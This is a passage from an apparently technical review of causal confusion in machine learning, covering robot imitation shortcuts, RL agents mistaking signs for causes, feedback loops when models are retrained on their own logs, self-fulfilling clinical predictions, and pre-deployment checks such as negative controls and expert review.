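More demonstrations of the same kind need not help. Let d be the decision, s the familiar cue (the gripper has closed) and e the evidence that ought to matter (whether the gripper is holding anything). The information that the evidence adds about the decision once the cue is known is I(d; e | s). It is zero in these recordings because the decision after closing never varies, and a thousand more successful grasps would leave it at zero. The fire table has a similar gap when residents call the brigade to every large fire, because the cell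 for large fires without a call is empty.

Liu and colleagues added segments of random movement and failed attempts, each with a new label describing what the robot was actually doing. This lowered the failure rate to 44 percent. Also adding more detailed instructions and distracting objects in the camera view lowered it to 24 percent. They point out that relabelling can't teach a robot to reopen its gripper and try again if nobody has recorded that.

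### Cues that override the instruction, and instructions that override sight

The misleading cue can also be something unrelated to the robot's earlier actions, such as the camera angle. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained models on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own angle. They then swapped the angles and counted how often a model attempted the task that matched the camera angle instead of the one it was instructed to do. The model π0 did so in 99 percent of trials, and π0.5 did so in all of them.

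The researchers' choice of camera angle for each task created this correlation, not the robot's movements. Gerigk and colleagues could also use the models' internal activity on the first frame, before the robot had moved, to predict which models would follow the view. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, this measure ranked the models in nearly the same order as their behaviour did (Kendall's τ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Feedback from earlier mistakes can't explain an error already present on the first frame.

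The data do not fully explain the error either. A smaller model, SmolVLA, was trained on the same demonstrations and never attempted the wrong task, though it completed the right one in only 10 percent of the swapped trials.

Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, resembles Wen and colleagues' adversary. An extra network is trained to predict the task from the visual features alone, while those features are trained to make its predictions fail. The task then becomes easier to identify from the instruction than from the visual features. For π0, attempts at the wrong task fell from 99 percent to zero and success in the swapped trials rose from 0 to 48 percent, with almost no loss under the original camera angles. For π0.5, task scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, and performance under the original angles fell from 66 to 45 percent.

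A new classifier could still identify the task from the images after scrubbing, so the cue was still there. Gerigk and colleagues think the visual signal changed too much during training for the policy to depend on it. They tested only pairs of tasks, and the method needs a label for each one.

Instructions can also mislead a policy. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of six models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the object in its new position in 42 of 200 trials. The researchers also left a scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three models still went to the location for the scene's original task. The π models usually went to where the newly requested object had been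 during training, so they had learned to associate the words with a location.

Inside π0.5, the parts of the network that process the object's name did attend to its new position. Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction could influence the movement. Under a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route from words to movement raised it to 64. The model had therefore located the object and was using that information, but the remembered location usually determined where it moved. With the direct route blocked and the objects in their original places, the model still reached the right one in 199 of 200 trials, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict.

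### When copying is the exact solution

More varied demonstrations could in principle expose most of these shortcuts. Guo and colleagues describe a case where the shortcut is built into the training target. A large robot model, which they leave unchanged, proposes each movement. When it goes wrong, a human operator takes over, and a small second network learns to correct it. The robot's movement is the sum of the two outputs, so the training target for the correction is

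correction = operator's action − base model's action

If the small network receives the base model's proposal as input, it can learn to cancel the proposal, and it then has to learn the operator's whole action from the camera images by itself. Suppose the base model proposes moving the gripper 5 centimetres and the operator moves it 3. The small network's target is the difference, −2, which it can produce as 3 − 5 by copying the 5 from its input. If the proposal were 8 centimetres, it would produce 3 − 8, and adding this to the proposal would again give 3.

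Guo and colleagues prove that learning a correction to the base model's proposal is the same problem as cloning the operator. For any correction Δ that depends on the proposal b and the other inputs, define a policy f = b + Δ. The error of Δ on its target then equals the error of f in predicting the operator's action. Each Δ corresponds to exactly one f, so the best correction is the best clone's output minus b. This holds for any number of examples. More data could improve the clone, but the best correction would still cancel the base model's proposal.

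To fix this, they give the small network only the proposal's length. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base model succeeded in 57.5 percent of trials. Adding a correction network that received the full proposal lowered this to 40 percent, although the pad covered more of the target on average. When the network received only the length, success rose to 95 percent. On a real robot that plugged connectors into sockets, two hours of human corrections raised success from 10 to 53 percent over 30 trials. Retraining the base model on the same amount of human correction raised it to 20 percent.

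The theorem doesn't fully explain why this remedy works, because it allows the correction to be any function of its inputs. If the base model's proposal depends only on images and positions that the correction network also receives, a powerful enough correction network could compute the proposal and cancel it as before. The remedy probably works because the correction network is too small to reproduce the base model, which makes a modest correction easier to learn.

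## Systems that learn from the results of their own actions

A system that acts and observes the results has an advantage over one that learns from other people's records, because it can act for reasons unrelated to the danger. Whether this removes the error depends on how the system chooses its actions and what it records about them.

### A few random calls

Suppose the town keeps its first system, which always advises against calling the brigade, but adds a lottery that sends the brigade to one fire in ten. Of the next 1,000 fires, the brigade attends about 80 small and 20 large ones. These cause an average of (80 × 5 + 20 × 100) / 100 = 24 thousand of damage, and the other 900 cause an average of 48 thousand. Comparing the two averages now gives the true effect of calling, even though nobody recorded the fires' sizes.

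A few random calls are enough to show this. If each fire does exactly the average damage of its cell in the table, 20 random calls in a thousand fires make the difference about 2.7 times its standard error. The lottery also saves money here, because calling helps. In a town that always called, a lottery would mean not calling for some fires, at an average extra cost of 24 thousand each.

The town also has to keep the new records apart from the old ones. If it pools them, then after the first year of the lottery attended fires average 57.8 thousand and unattended ones 33.2 thousand, so the system still advises against calling. Its advice would not change until the fifth year.

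### The barometer experiment

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) describes a small test of whether standard learning agents confuse a sign of good weather with its cause. The agent is a dog in Scotland that wants to go for a walk. It can see the current weather and a barometer, and at each step it can wait, leave with a coat, leave without one, or press a button that sets the barometer to "high".

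Air pressure is high half the time, at random. The barometer shows it correctly 90 percent of the time, and high pressure brings sun at the next step 90 percent of the time. The dog receives a reward of 8 for walking in the sun without a coat and 4 for walking in the rain with one. It receives −8 for walking in the sun with a coat or in the rain without one, and −1 for each step spent indoors.

Sun follows a genuine high reading 82 percent of the time, so leaving without a coat after one is worth 5.12 on average. After a press, the reading carries no information about the pressure, and leaving without a coat is worth 0 on average. The best strategy is to wait for a genuine high reading.

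Ashton trained two algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each. DQN is a form of Q-learning that trains a neural network on stored past experience. It is off-policy, so it can learn about one policy from actions taken under another. A2C is on-policy, so it learns only from actions taken under its current policy.

| | Mean reward, pressure visible | Mean reward, pressure hidden | Runs that learned to press, pressure hidden |
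|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5.39 | 2.05 | 10 of 10 |
| A2C | 4.80 | 4.15 | 0 of 10 |

When pressure was hidden, the rewards matched what the two strategies should earn. Half of all episodes begin with a high reading and are worth 5.12. In the other half, a dog that presses loses 1 and then takes a walk worth nothing. Overall, pressing averages 2.06 and waiting averages 4.12. In a second experiment, where pressure tended to persist from one step to the next, DQN again learned to press in all ten runs and A2C in none. Their mean rewards were 0.87 and 3.58, respectively.

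Ashton suggests that DQN failed because of its memory and its off-policy updates. The memory mixes walks after genuine high readings with walks after forced ones, so good results from the first kind also count in favour of pressing. This explanation is a hypothesis, since the experiment did not vary either feature separately.

A simpler explanation is that the agent's inputs contain no record of the press, so it can't distinguish a forced high reading from a real one. In Q-learning, an action's value depends partly on the value of the situation it leads to. Pressing always leads to a high reading, while waiting leads to one only half the time. DQN will therefore value pressing above waiting as long as it values a high reading above a low one, even without a store of old experience.

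But A2C had the same inputs and never learned to press, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. The two algorithms probably differ in what they penalize after a bad walk. Standard A2C adds up the rewards from several steps after an action, so a soaking after a press counts against the press. DQN's one-step update counts the soaking against "barometer high", where the good walks after genuine readings outweigh it.

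Forgetting explains why DQN did not learn to wait, but not why all ten runs preferred pressing the button to putting on the coat. When the reading is low, the dog can also put on its coat and go, which is worth 1.84. If the dog's early actions are random, 60 percent of the high readings it sees are genuine, and DQN estimates that pressing the button is worth 1.92. As the dog presses more often, the genuine share falls to half and the estimate falls to 1.43, which is less than the coat is worth.

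Giving DQN its previous action as an input would test the explanation directly. Ashton concedes that a longer record of states and actions may solve the problem, but argues that in real applications an action's effects can last so long that adding more history stops helping.

### Habits that hold only on the usual path

An agent can also have the information it needs but learn to ignore it. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) uses the term "policy confounding" for one way this happens. As an agent settles into a routine, its behaviour creates correlations between its observations, and it may come to rely on those correlations instead.

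The paper's main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which goal gives a reward of +1. The other goal gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent can remember the signal, and at first it needs to. Once it has learned a separate shortest path to each goal, though, its location is enough to determine which signal it saw, because it is on the green path only after a green signal. It can then forget the signal without losing any reward.

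The researchers tested this by adding a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, another on-policy method, could no longer choose the correct goal. Their scores on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as the agents settled on their preferred paths.

The formal definition uses the do-notation from the first section. Let Φ(s) be the part of the situation s that the agent uses, and R^π(Φ(s), a) the reward it expects for action a under its policy π. The policy confounds Φ if, for some situation and action,

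R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same kind of inequality holds for predictions of the next situation. Under the agent's usual policy, being at the green goal means a reward of +1. If someone puts the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward may be +1 or −1.

The fire system could learn such a habit if it made two decisions, first whether to call the brigade and then whether to evacuate the neighbours. If it calls the brigade only for large fires, "brigade called" predicts the need for evacuation as well as size does, and a network may stop using size for the second decision. If the town later decides to call the brigade for every fire, the system would start evacuating neighbours for small fires, such as a burning dustbin.

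DQN did well in this maze, the reverse of what Ashton found, so neither kind of algorithm is safer in general. With a memory of 100,000 experiences, DQN still handled the ice long after it had settled on the best paths. With a memory of only the latest 10,000, it failed as PPO had, because the memory soon held little besides its recent routine. The results differ from Ashton's because the inputs in the maze included the deciding variable, the signal, so varied experience taught the network to keep using it, whereas the inputs in the barometer problem lacked the deciding variable, the press, so varied experience only mixed together cases that the network could not tell apart.

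The problem can occur without memory. In another maze, the agent could see which row it was in at every step, but its best route never entered the bottom row. PPO therefore learned to ignore that input, and the agent failed when a diversion sent it to the bottom row. Random actions often helped. When Suau and colleagues replaced 20 percent of PPO's actions with random ones in the icy maze, its performance no longer declined. Random actions were not enough in a third environment, where the agent had to remember whether it had picked up a key.

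These worlds are very small, and the researchers leave open how common the problem is in realistic ones. They do cite earlier reports of agents that relied on timers, body posture or their own previous actions to tell how far an episode had gone. The follow-up *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes the problem from causal confusion in imitation, where the learner does not help create the misleading correlations.

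### Taking one's own action as evidence

Sequence models trained to imitate experts can make a related mistake while they act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls it a self-delusion and explains it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A model watches many such games without being told where the prize is, and correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize.

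When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked, although the true probability is still one half.

Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. If an expert chose the action, the model should update its belief by

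P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) · P(a | θ′) · P(o | θ′, a)

where the sum runs over every possible value θ′ of the hidden fact. If the model chose the action itself without knowing θ, the correct update is

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) · P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) · P(o | θ′, a)

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken this action. It belongs in the first formula because the expert's choice reveals what the expert knew.

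In the fire log, θ is the fire's size and the residents are the experts. A sequence model that has learned the residents' habits without seeing the fires' sizes may decide by chance not to call. Conditioning on that decision as if a resident had made it lowers the probability that the fire is large from 20 percent to 2.7 percent. The model would then make any later decision, such as whether to wake the neighbours, as if the fire were almost certainly small. Under the second formula, the probability stays at 20 percent until the model observes something about the fire.

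Further observations do not always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, the best of which pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If a model treats its own choices as the expert's, each time it plays a machine it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, by six. A loss then divides those odds by only three, so a losing play still doubles them.

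In one run, such a model played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although only five rounds paid out. It mostly stuck to wrong machines in two of three runs. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it ended up playing mainly the best machine in all three runs. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the arithmetic above shows why the first model gets stuck.

The same reasoning applies when a user asks a sequence model for a good outcome. Choosing the target is an action, and conditioning on the target gives the model false information about the hidden situation. When the town requested damage of 10 thousand or less, the model acted as if the fire were small.

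The mistake does little harm when observations reveal the hidden fact, because a model that can see the flames has little to infer from its own decision. When observations don't reveal it, more recordings of the expert won't help, because the expert's knowledge influenced every one of them. Ortega and colleagues instead let the model act during training, and train it at each step towards what an informed expert would have done. Like DAgger, this method requires an expert who is available to answer. Ortega and colleagues describe learning the same thing from recordings alone as an open problem.

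### Retraining on the system's own logs

Most deployed systems learn only when their owners retrain them, from time to time, on recent records. By then, those records reflect the system's own advice. In its first year, the town's original system predicts damage of 15.1 thousand per fire, but the town observes 48 thousand. Retraining may not correct this error, even though it is obvious.

If the town retrains on the new log alone, the system has no attended fires to compare with the 48 thousand. If the town adds the old log, the estimate for calling stays at 70.8 thousand, because the new log contains no calls. The estimate for not calling rises to 34 thousand after one year and approaches 48 thousand over time. This makes the system better at predicting the damage from unattended fires, but the estimate always stays below 70.8 thousand, so the system keeps recommending that the town not call.

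A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) argues that in decisions like this, a policy that keeps some randomness can learn the best rule from the data it generates, but a fixed cut-off can't. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a lender who keeps retraining only on accepted applicants can end up with a model arbitrarily far from the one that retraining on everyone would produce, even if the lender's decisions have no effect on how people behave.

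Often, though, the predictions change the outcomes. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, studied risk scores that doctors see and act on. The original score ρ₀ estimates the risk E[Y | X] of an outcome Y for a patient with characteristics X. Its replacement, fitted to later records, estimates E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)], the risk when doctors have seen the old score. Suppose the old score shows that a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission, and doctors take their patients off it. A new score that links the original prescriptions to the later admissions will then underestimate the drug's danger. If the new score replaces the old one, doctors lose the warning that had kept those patients safe.

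Repeated retraining can make the predictions alternate between high and low. Under the earlier rule, the town sent the brigade only to fires with expected damage above 150 thousand, so the brigade left large fires to burn when the model predicted 110 thousand. If the town retrains every year, the next model predicts 200 thousand, the brigade attends every large fire, and damage falls to 100 thousand. The following year's model predicts 100 thousand, the brigade stays away, and damage returns to 200 thousand. The predictions alternate between 100 and 200 thousand for as long as the town keeps retraining, and each is wrong in the year the town uses it.

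The predictions can settle if the town responds more gradually. Suppose it sends the brigade to half of large fires when the prediction is 100 thousand and to all of them when it is 200 thousand, with the share rising linearly in between. Successive predictions are then 110, 145, 127.5 and 136.3 thousand, and they approach 133.3 thousand. At that point the prediction is correct given the response it causes, and the brigade attends two thirds of large fires.

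Liley and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let h be the function that turns one year's score into the next. Because a higher score prompts a larger intervention, h slopes downwards and has exactly one point z₀ where h(z₀) = z₀. If the slope at z₀ is −1 or steeper, scores that start anywhere else never settle and end up alternating between two values. They also give conditions under which the scores converge, but argue that neither convergence nor alternation is desirable. A converged score describes the risk that remains after doctors have responded to it, so it is a poor guide to who needs the intervention.

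The theorem assumes that the town or hospital discards older data and that the score fits each year's records perfectly, so real scores may behave less regularly. But the underlying problem does arise in practice. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of SPARRA, a score used in Scotland. Family doctors could already see the third version and act on it, and the developers recognise that this complicates its replacement.

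### Predictions that make themselves true

People in the original town can see that its fires do far more damage than the system predicted, but other harmful systems give a weaker warning or none.

Suppose a neighbouring town has the same kinds of fire, but its brigade attends all of them. The town's model correctly predicts 5 thousand of damage for small fires and 100 thousand for large ones. The town is short of engines and decides that fighting large fires is futile, so it sends the brigade only to small ones. Large fires now cause 200 thousand of damage each, and average damage rises from 24 to 44 thousand per fire. The model still ranks every large fire above every small one, and the gap in actual damage has grown, so anyone who checks only the ranking will conclude that the model works well.

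van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a medical example. A hospital wants to give fewer patients with end-stage cancer radiotherapy, which has side effects, and reserves it for those whom a model expects to live longest. These are patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC holds up or improves.

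van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple setting, where a single yes-or-no characteristic divides the patients and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital now gives it only to the group with the better prognosis, the AUC can't fall. Whether a rise is good news depends on what the hospital did before. If it used to treat everyone, the rise comes from worse outcomes among the patients who lost the treatment. If it used to treat no one, the rise comes from better outcomes among those who gained it. In simulations with realistic treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

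Calibration, by contrast, measures whether a model's predictions match the average outcomes of the people who receive them. It fails at once in the neighbouring town, because the model predicts 100 thousand in damage for large fires that now do 200 thousand. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated in use only if each group gets the same treatment as before or the treatment makes no difference to the groups where it changed. A model that changes outcomes, for better or worse, therefore can't be calibrated both on the old records and in use.

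A drop in calibration is therefore ambiguous. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids, the blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A hospital that judged the model by accuracy alone might switch it off even though its warnings were helping patients.

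Retraining can also restore the calibration of a harmful model. In a hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital decides not to offer ECMO, the heart and lung machine, to patients with less than a 10 percent chance of survival. The model predicts a 9 percent chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Such patients no longer get ECMO, and they die. After the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, it predicts a 0 percent chance for such patients, which matches their outcomes.

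After retraining, the neighbouring town's model would likewise predict 200 thousand for large fires and be exactly right every year. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the retrained model was never calibrated on the records from before the policy changed. But someone who sees only the current model and the current outcomes will find no error. To see the loss, they would have to compare those outcomes with how patients or fires fared under the earlier policy, or with outcomes in places that do things differently.

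Doctors who predict recovery after brain injury face this problem even without a learned system. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* considers a prognostic test based on brain recordings. When the test wrongly predicts a poor outcome and doctors withdraw treatment, the patient has a poor outcome, so the prediction appears correct in the records. These cases then enter the data that researchers might use to refine the test with machine learning.

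*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That would weaken the loop but shrink the dataset. In the neighbouring town, the model would have nothing recent to learn from about large fires, because the policy influenced all of them. Among patients, the remaining cases would be those whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis, perhaps because they saw a reason for hope that isn't in the records.

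### When acting on the error costs little

All of these loops preserve or worsen the original mistake. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (Spiegler, 2021) identifies a case where acting on a reversed cause does no damage. One of its examples is inflation forecasting. Businesses and households observe money supply growth θ and make a forecast a of inflation x. Employment y then responds to inflation, but the forecasters treat employment as an independent cause of inflation.

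The true relations in his model are

x = θ − γa + ε

y = x − λa + η

where γ and λ lie between 0 and 1, and ε and η are independent noise. In the inflation example γ is 0, because the forecast does not affect inflation. The number λ measures how far the forecast cancels the effect of inflation on employment. If λ is 1, employment responds only to inflation that nobody expected. The decision-maker wants a to be as close to x as possible and loses (x − a)². Someone who understood the system would choose a = θ / (1 + γ).

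The mistaken decision-maker has plenty of data and reaches a different answer in three steps. Let τ be the variance of ε divided by the variance of η, and let β = τ / (1 + τ).

1. The data show that the expected value of x, given θ, a and y, is (1 − β)θ + (βλ + βγ − γ)a + βy.
2. The decision-maker believes that y is independent of θ and a, and so replaces it with its overall average, which is 0.
3. Setting a equal to the resulting forecast gives a = θ / (1 + γ + τ(1 − λ)).

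The error adds the term τ(1 − λ), which makes the decision-maker respond too weakly to θ. With γ = 0 and equal noise in the two relations, the forecast moves half as much as it should when λ is 0, two thirds as much when λ is 0.5, and the right amount when λ is 1.

In that last case y equals the forecasting error, x − a, plus noise. A correct forecast leaves an error unrelated to anything the forecaster knew beforehand, so treating y as independent of θ and a is harmless, even though the forecaster is still wrong about the causes. The same assumption would not be harmless for an outside observer whose actions had no effect on y, which is why Spiegler suggests that reverse causation may sometimes be a bigger problem for the scientists who study a decision than for the people who make it.

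The protection is complete only if the action fully offsets the effect of x on y, and the derivation also assumes linear relations, normally distributed noise and a squared loss. The protection also depends on the exact mistake. If the decision-maker has the direction between x and y right but overlooks that the action affects y, and through y also x, the decision gets worse as the action's effect on y gets stronger. The decision is correct for any value of λ if the decision-maker reverses the direction but recognises that the action affects y. Spiegler warns that the same misperceptions would do more harm if the variables were not normally distributed.

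This result doesn't cover the town's first system, because that system misjudges how its own action affects the damage. The barometer agent is closer to another case Spiegler mentions, in which an action and an independent variable both affect a third variable, and the decision-maker believes the action changes the independent variable through the third. The button and the air pressure both affect the reading, and the dog presses the button as if a high reading would bring the sun. Pressing has no effect on the weather, so no offsetting effect limits the loss, and DQN earned about half as much as A2C.

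## Detecting the error before deployment

Developers usually test a model by holding back some records during training and measuring how well it predicts them. This test can't detect the errors described so far, because a causal model in which the brigade helps and one in which it harms can generate exactly the same records. No score calculated from those records can show which model is correct.

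### Opposite effects, identical records

Suppose the town's log records only whether anyone called the brigade and how much damage the fire did. For simplicity, assume each fire does exactly the average damage of its cell in the first section's table. In 8 percent of the records, someone called and the damage was 5 thousand, and in 18 percent someone called and it was 100 thousand. In 72 percent nobody called and the damage was 10 thousand, and in 2 percent nobody called and it was 200 thousand.

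The section on learned policies described two worlds that fit this log. As causal models, they look like this:

| | Helpful brigade | Harmful brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Who calls | 10% of residents at small fires, 90% at large ones | 26% of residents, purely by chance |
| Damage after a call | 5 if small, 100 if large | 5 with probability 0.308, 100 with probability 0.692 |
| Damage without a call | 10 if small, 200 if large | 10 with probability 0.973, 200 with probability 0.027 |
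| Mean damage if the town always calls | 24 | 70.8 |
| Mean damage if the town never calls | 48 | 15.1 |

In the first model, 20 percent of fires are large, and the brigade is called to 10 percent of the small ones. The share of records with a call and damage of 5 thousand is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. In the second model, all fires start out alike. The brigade is called to 26 percent of them, and 30.8 percent of those end with damage of 5 thousand, so the share is again 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.08. The other three combinations of call and damage also have the same shares in both models. But the brigade reduces damage by 24 thousand per fire in the first model and increases it by 55.6 thousand in the second.

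A model like the second exists for any log of actions a and outcomes y:

1. Draw the action with its recorded frequency, P(a).
2. Draw the outcome from the recorded distribution P(y | a), using randomness unrelated to step 1.

The resulting records follow P(a) · P(y | a), the same distribution as the log. Nothing in this model influences both the action and the outcome, so P(y | do(a)) equals P(y | a), and the crude comparison is correct in the model even if it is wrong in the real town. A third model, in which the brigade has no effect, also fits the log. In that model, each fire belongs to one of four hidden types, and the type determines both whether anyone calls and how much burns. Average damage is then 29.6 thousand whatever the town does.

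Held-back records come from the same town, so all three models assign them the same probability. More generally, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) restates a theorem that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions. An effective check must therefore use something besides the log, such as the timing of events, an expert's knowledge or an assumption about how the variables are related.

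Logged data can still refute some claims. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) study simulators that predict how a real process will respond to actions. They show that logged data can't certify such a simulator without assumptions such as no hidden confounding, so they look for predictions that must be wrong even if the data are confounded.

We can apply the idea to the town if we assume that no fire can do more than 200 thousand of damage. Under a policy of never calling, the 740 unattended fires would cause the same damage as before, an average of 15.1 thousand, and each of the 260 attended fires could cause anything from 0 to 200 thousand. The average over all the fires therefore lies between 0.74 × 15.1 ≈ 11.2 thousand and 11.2 + 0.26 × 200 = 63.2 thousand. These bounds rule out a simulator that predicts 5 thousand, but not one that predicts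 15.1 thousand. Cornish and colleagues extended such bounds to sequences of actions and used them to test a simulator of human physiology against the records of sepsis patients.

### Dating and removing inputs

The easiest check is to write down when each input became available and when people began to respond. Developers can then drop every input recorded after the response began and retrain. A sharp fall in accuracy means the model had been relying on traces of the response. For example, the cloned policy that called whenever it heard a siren would lose accuracy once the siren was removed from its inputs.

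It can be hard to tell when a response began. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict when children on ventilators could have their breathing tubes removed. Staff prepare for this in advance, so a model could simply detect that they had already decided. The researchers therefore trained it to predict each child's status 12 hours later. The inputs still included ventilator settings, which staff choose, so preparations that began more than 12 hours ahead could have influenced the predictions. Dating the inputs also doesn't address ordinary confounders, such as a fire's size, which precedes the call but creates a spurious correlation when it is missing from the data.

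Another check is to train the same policy with and without a suspect input, then compare the two versions on both prediction error and behaviour in use. An input that lowers the error but worsens the behaviour is probably misleading the policy, as with the brake light, the siren and the car's recent path. In the stroke study, Rhee varied the reward instead of the inputs, and the apparent gain over doctors disappeared.

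Comparing behaviour requires a simulator or a setting where failures do little harm. Removing an input may also change little if the other inputs contain the same information. And some suspect inputs are useful, as recent camera frames were for the simulated cars, so a bad result doesn't always mean that the input should be removed.

### Reading the model and asking experts

If a model is simple enough to read, someone can look for effects with the wrong sign, which is how the pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule. But *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that readable rules can mislead if they capture spurious patterns. The town's first system is just two averages, so it is about as readable as a model can be. The averages alone seem to justify not calling the fire brigade, but anyone who knows what a fire brigade does will see that something is wrong.

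Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) made this kind of reading systematic in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*. They predicted death in hospital from 24,508 intensive-care cases in MIMIC-II, an earlier version of the database used in the sepsis studies.

1. They trained decision trees on 17 variables, such as age and blood pressure, and turned the branches into rules that each define a group of patients. A regression that discards unhelpful rules left 126.
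2. They showed each group's characteristics to 15 clinicians, without its death rate. The clinicians rated the group's risk on a five-point scale, from much lower than average to much higher.
3. They ranked the rules once by recorded death rate and once by the clinicians' average rating.
4. They investigated the rules with the largest differences between the two ranks.

The clinicians took 41 minutes on average, and their ratings mostly agreed with the data. Two of the largest disagreements revealed problems involving intubation, the insertion of a breathing tube, which was not among the variables.

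The first problem was with a coma score, on which low values normally mean that a patient barely responds. Staff could not assess intubated patients, who were recorded in the database with the lowest possible score. In the researchers' reconstruction of the group from a later version of the database, 19 percent of the intubated patients had died, compared with 28 percent of the non-intubated patients who scored below 8. The model had therefore learned that very low scores were less dangerous than the clinicians thought.

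The second concerned a measure of how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood, where high values are healthy. Clinicians rated patients with high values as low-risk, but their risk in the data was not low. The value was missing for 54 percent of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average. Nearly all the patients with missing values had no breathing tube, so a value well above the average often meant that the patient had one. Among patients with high values, 13 percent of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6 percent of those without, and the model was using the oxygen measure to detect the tube. Deleting the measure might not have helped, because a model could predict with 97 percent accuracy whether a patient had a tube from the other variables.

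The clinicians were sometimes wrong. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise in fair condition, and underestimated the danger of high blood levels of urea and bilirubin. A disagreement can point to an error, but someone still has to find out which side is wrong.

Gennatas and colleagues also removed from the model the rules with the most disagreement. This lowered its accuracy on held-back patients from the same data, but raised it on a recoded version of the same patients' records and on patients treated in later years. A developer who judged the model only by held-back records would have concluded that the clinicians' answers were useless. Removing too many rules also made the model worse. All of the patients came from one hospital.

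Digitale and colleagues later tried the method with 46 rules and 25 clinicians, and tested it at a second hospital. The clinicians' answers raised the AUC there from 0.791 to 0.799, a small but statistically significant gain, and made no significant difference at the first hospital. In the largest disagreement with the training data, the clinicians expected good results for a group in which no child had come off the ventilator successfully. The success rate in that group was 20 percent in the held-back data and 40 percent at the second hospital, so the zero in the training data was probably due to chance.

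Clinicians can only judge the variables that the rules mention. Plečko and Okanović (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, propose a way to find missing variables. They match pairs of patients who look alike in the records but received different treatments, and ask an expert who makes such decisions what could explain the difference. In the town, a researcher might show a resident two fires with identical log entries and learn that one was next to a shed full of gas canisters. The method depends on experts naming their reasons, and a hunch about a patient may be hard to put into words.

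### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the action can't have had an effect. If an association appears anyway, something else must be producing it and may also be distorting the main result.

A negative control can be an outcome that the action can't influence. Suppose 2 percent of small fires and 30 percent of large ones begin with an explosion. Calling the brigade can't cause an explosion that has already happened, yet explosions would appear in the records of 21 percent of attended fires and under 3 percent of unattended ones. The two groups therefore differed before anyone called. The control can also be an action that can't influence the outcome, such as a phone call that never connected. If fires with failed calls do more damage than fires that nobody tried to report, the brigade didn't cause the extra damage.

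Studies of influenza vaccines can check for bias by comparing death rates in summer, when influenza isn't circulating. The vaccine can't prevent influenza deaths then, so if vaccinated people still die less often, they were probably healthier to begin with. Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015), in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, reviewed 23 observational studies and judged 19 to be at high risk of bias. Confounding by indication affected 17 of these. It makes the vaccine look less effective because frail people are more likely to be offered it. Healthy-vaccinee bias, which affected five, makes the vaccine look more effective. If both are present, they could cancel out in the summer comparison, which would then detect neither.

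A negative control is informative only if the suspected confounder affects it. *Selecting the most informative positive and negative controls for self-controlled case series* requires a control to be causally related to the confounders of concern, and to either the action or the outcome but not both. By this standard, the vasopressin study's comparison of deaths in odd-numbered and even-numbered hours was a weak check, because a hidden difference in severity would give no reason to expect more deaths in one than in the other.

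A trial of an alert system can include a similar check. *Just Trial Once* (2025) compares patients for whom the system raised no alert with similar patients in a control group that had no alerts. Neither set of patients received an alert, so their outcomes should match. If they don't, the system must be affecting patients in some other way, perhaps because nurses are busy answering alerts about other patients.

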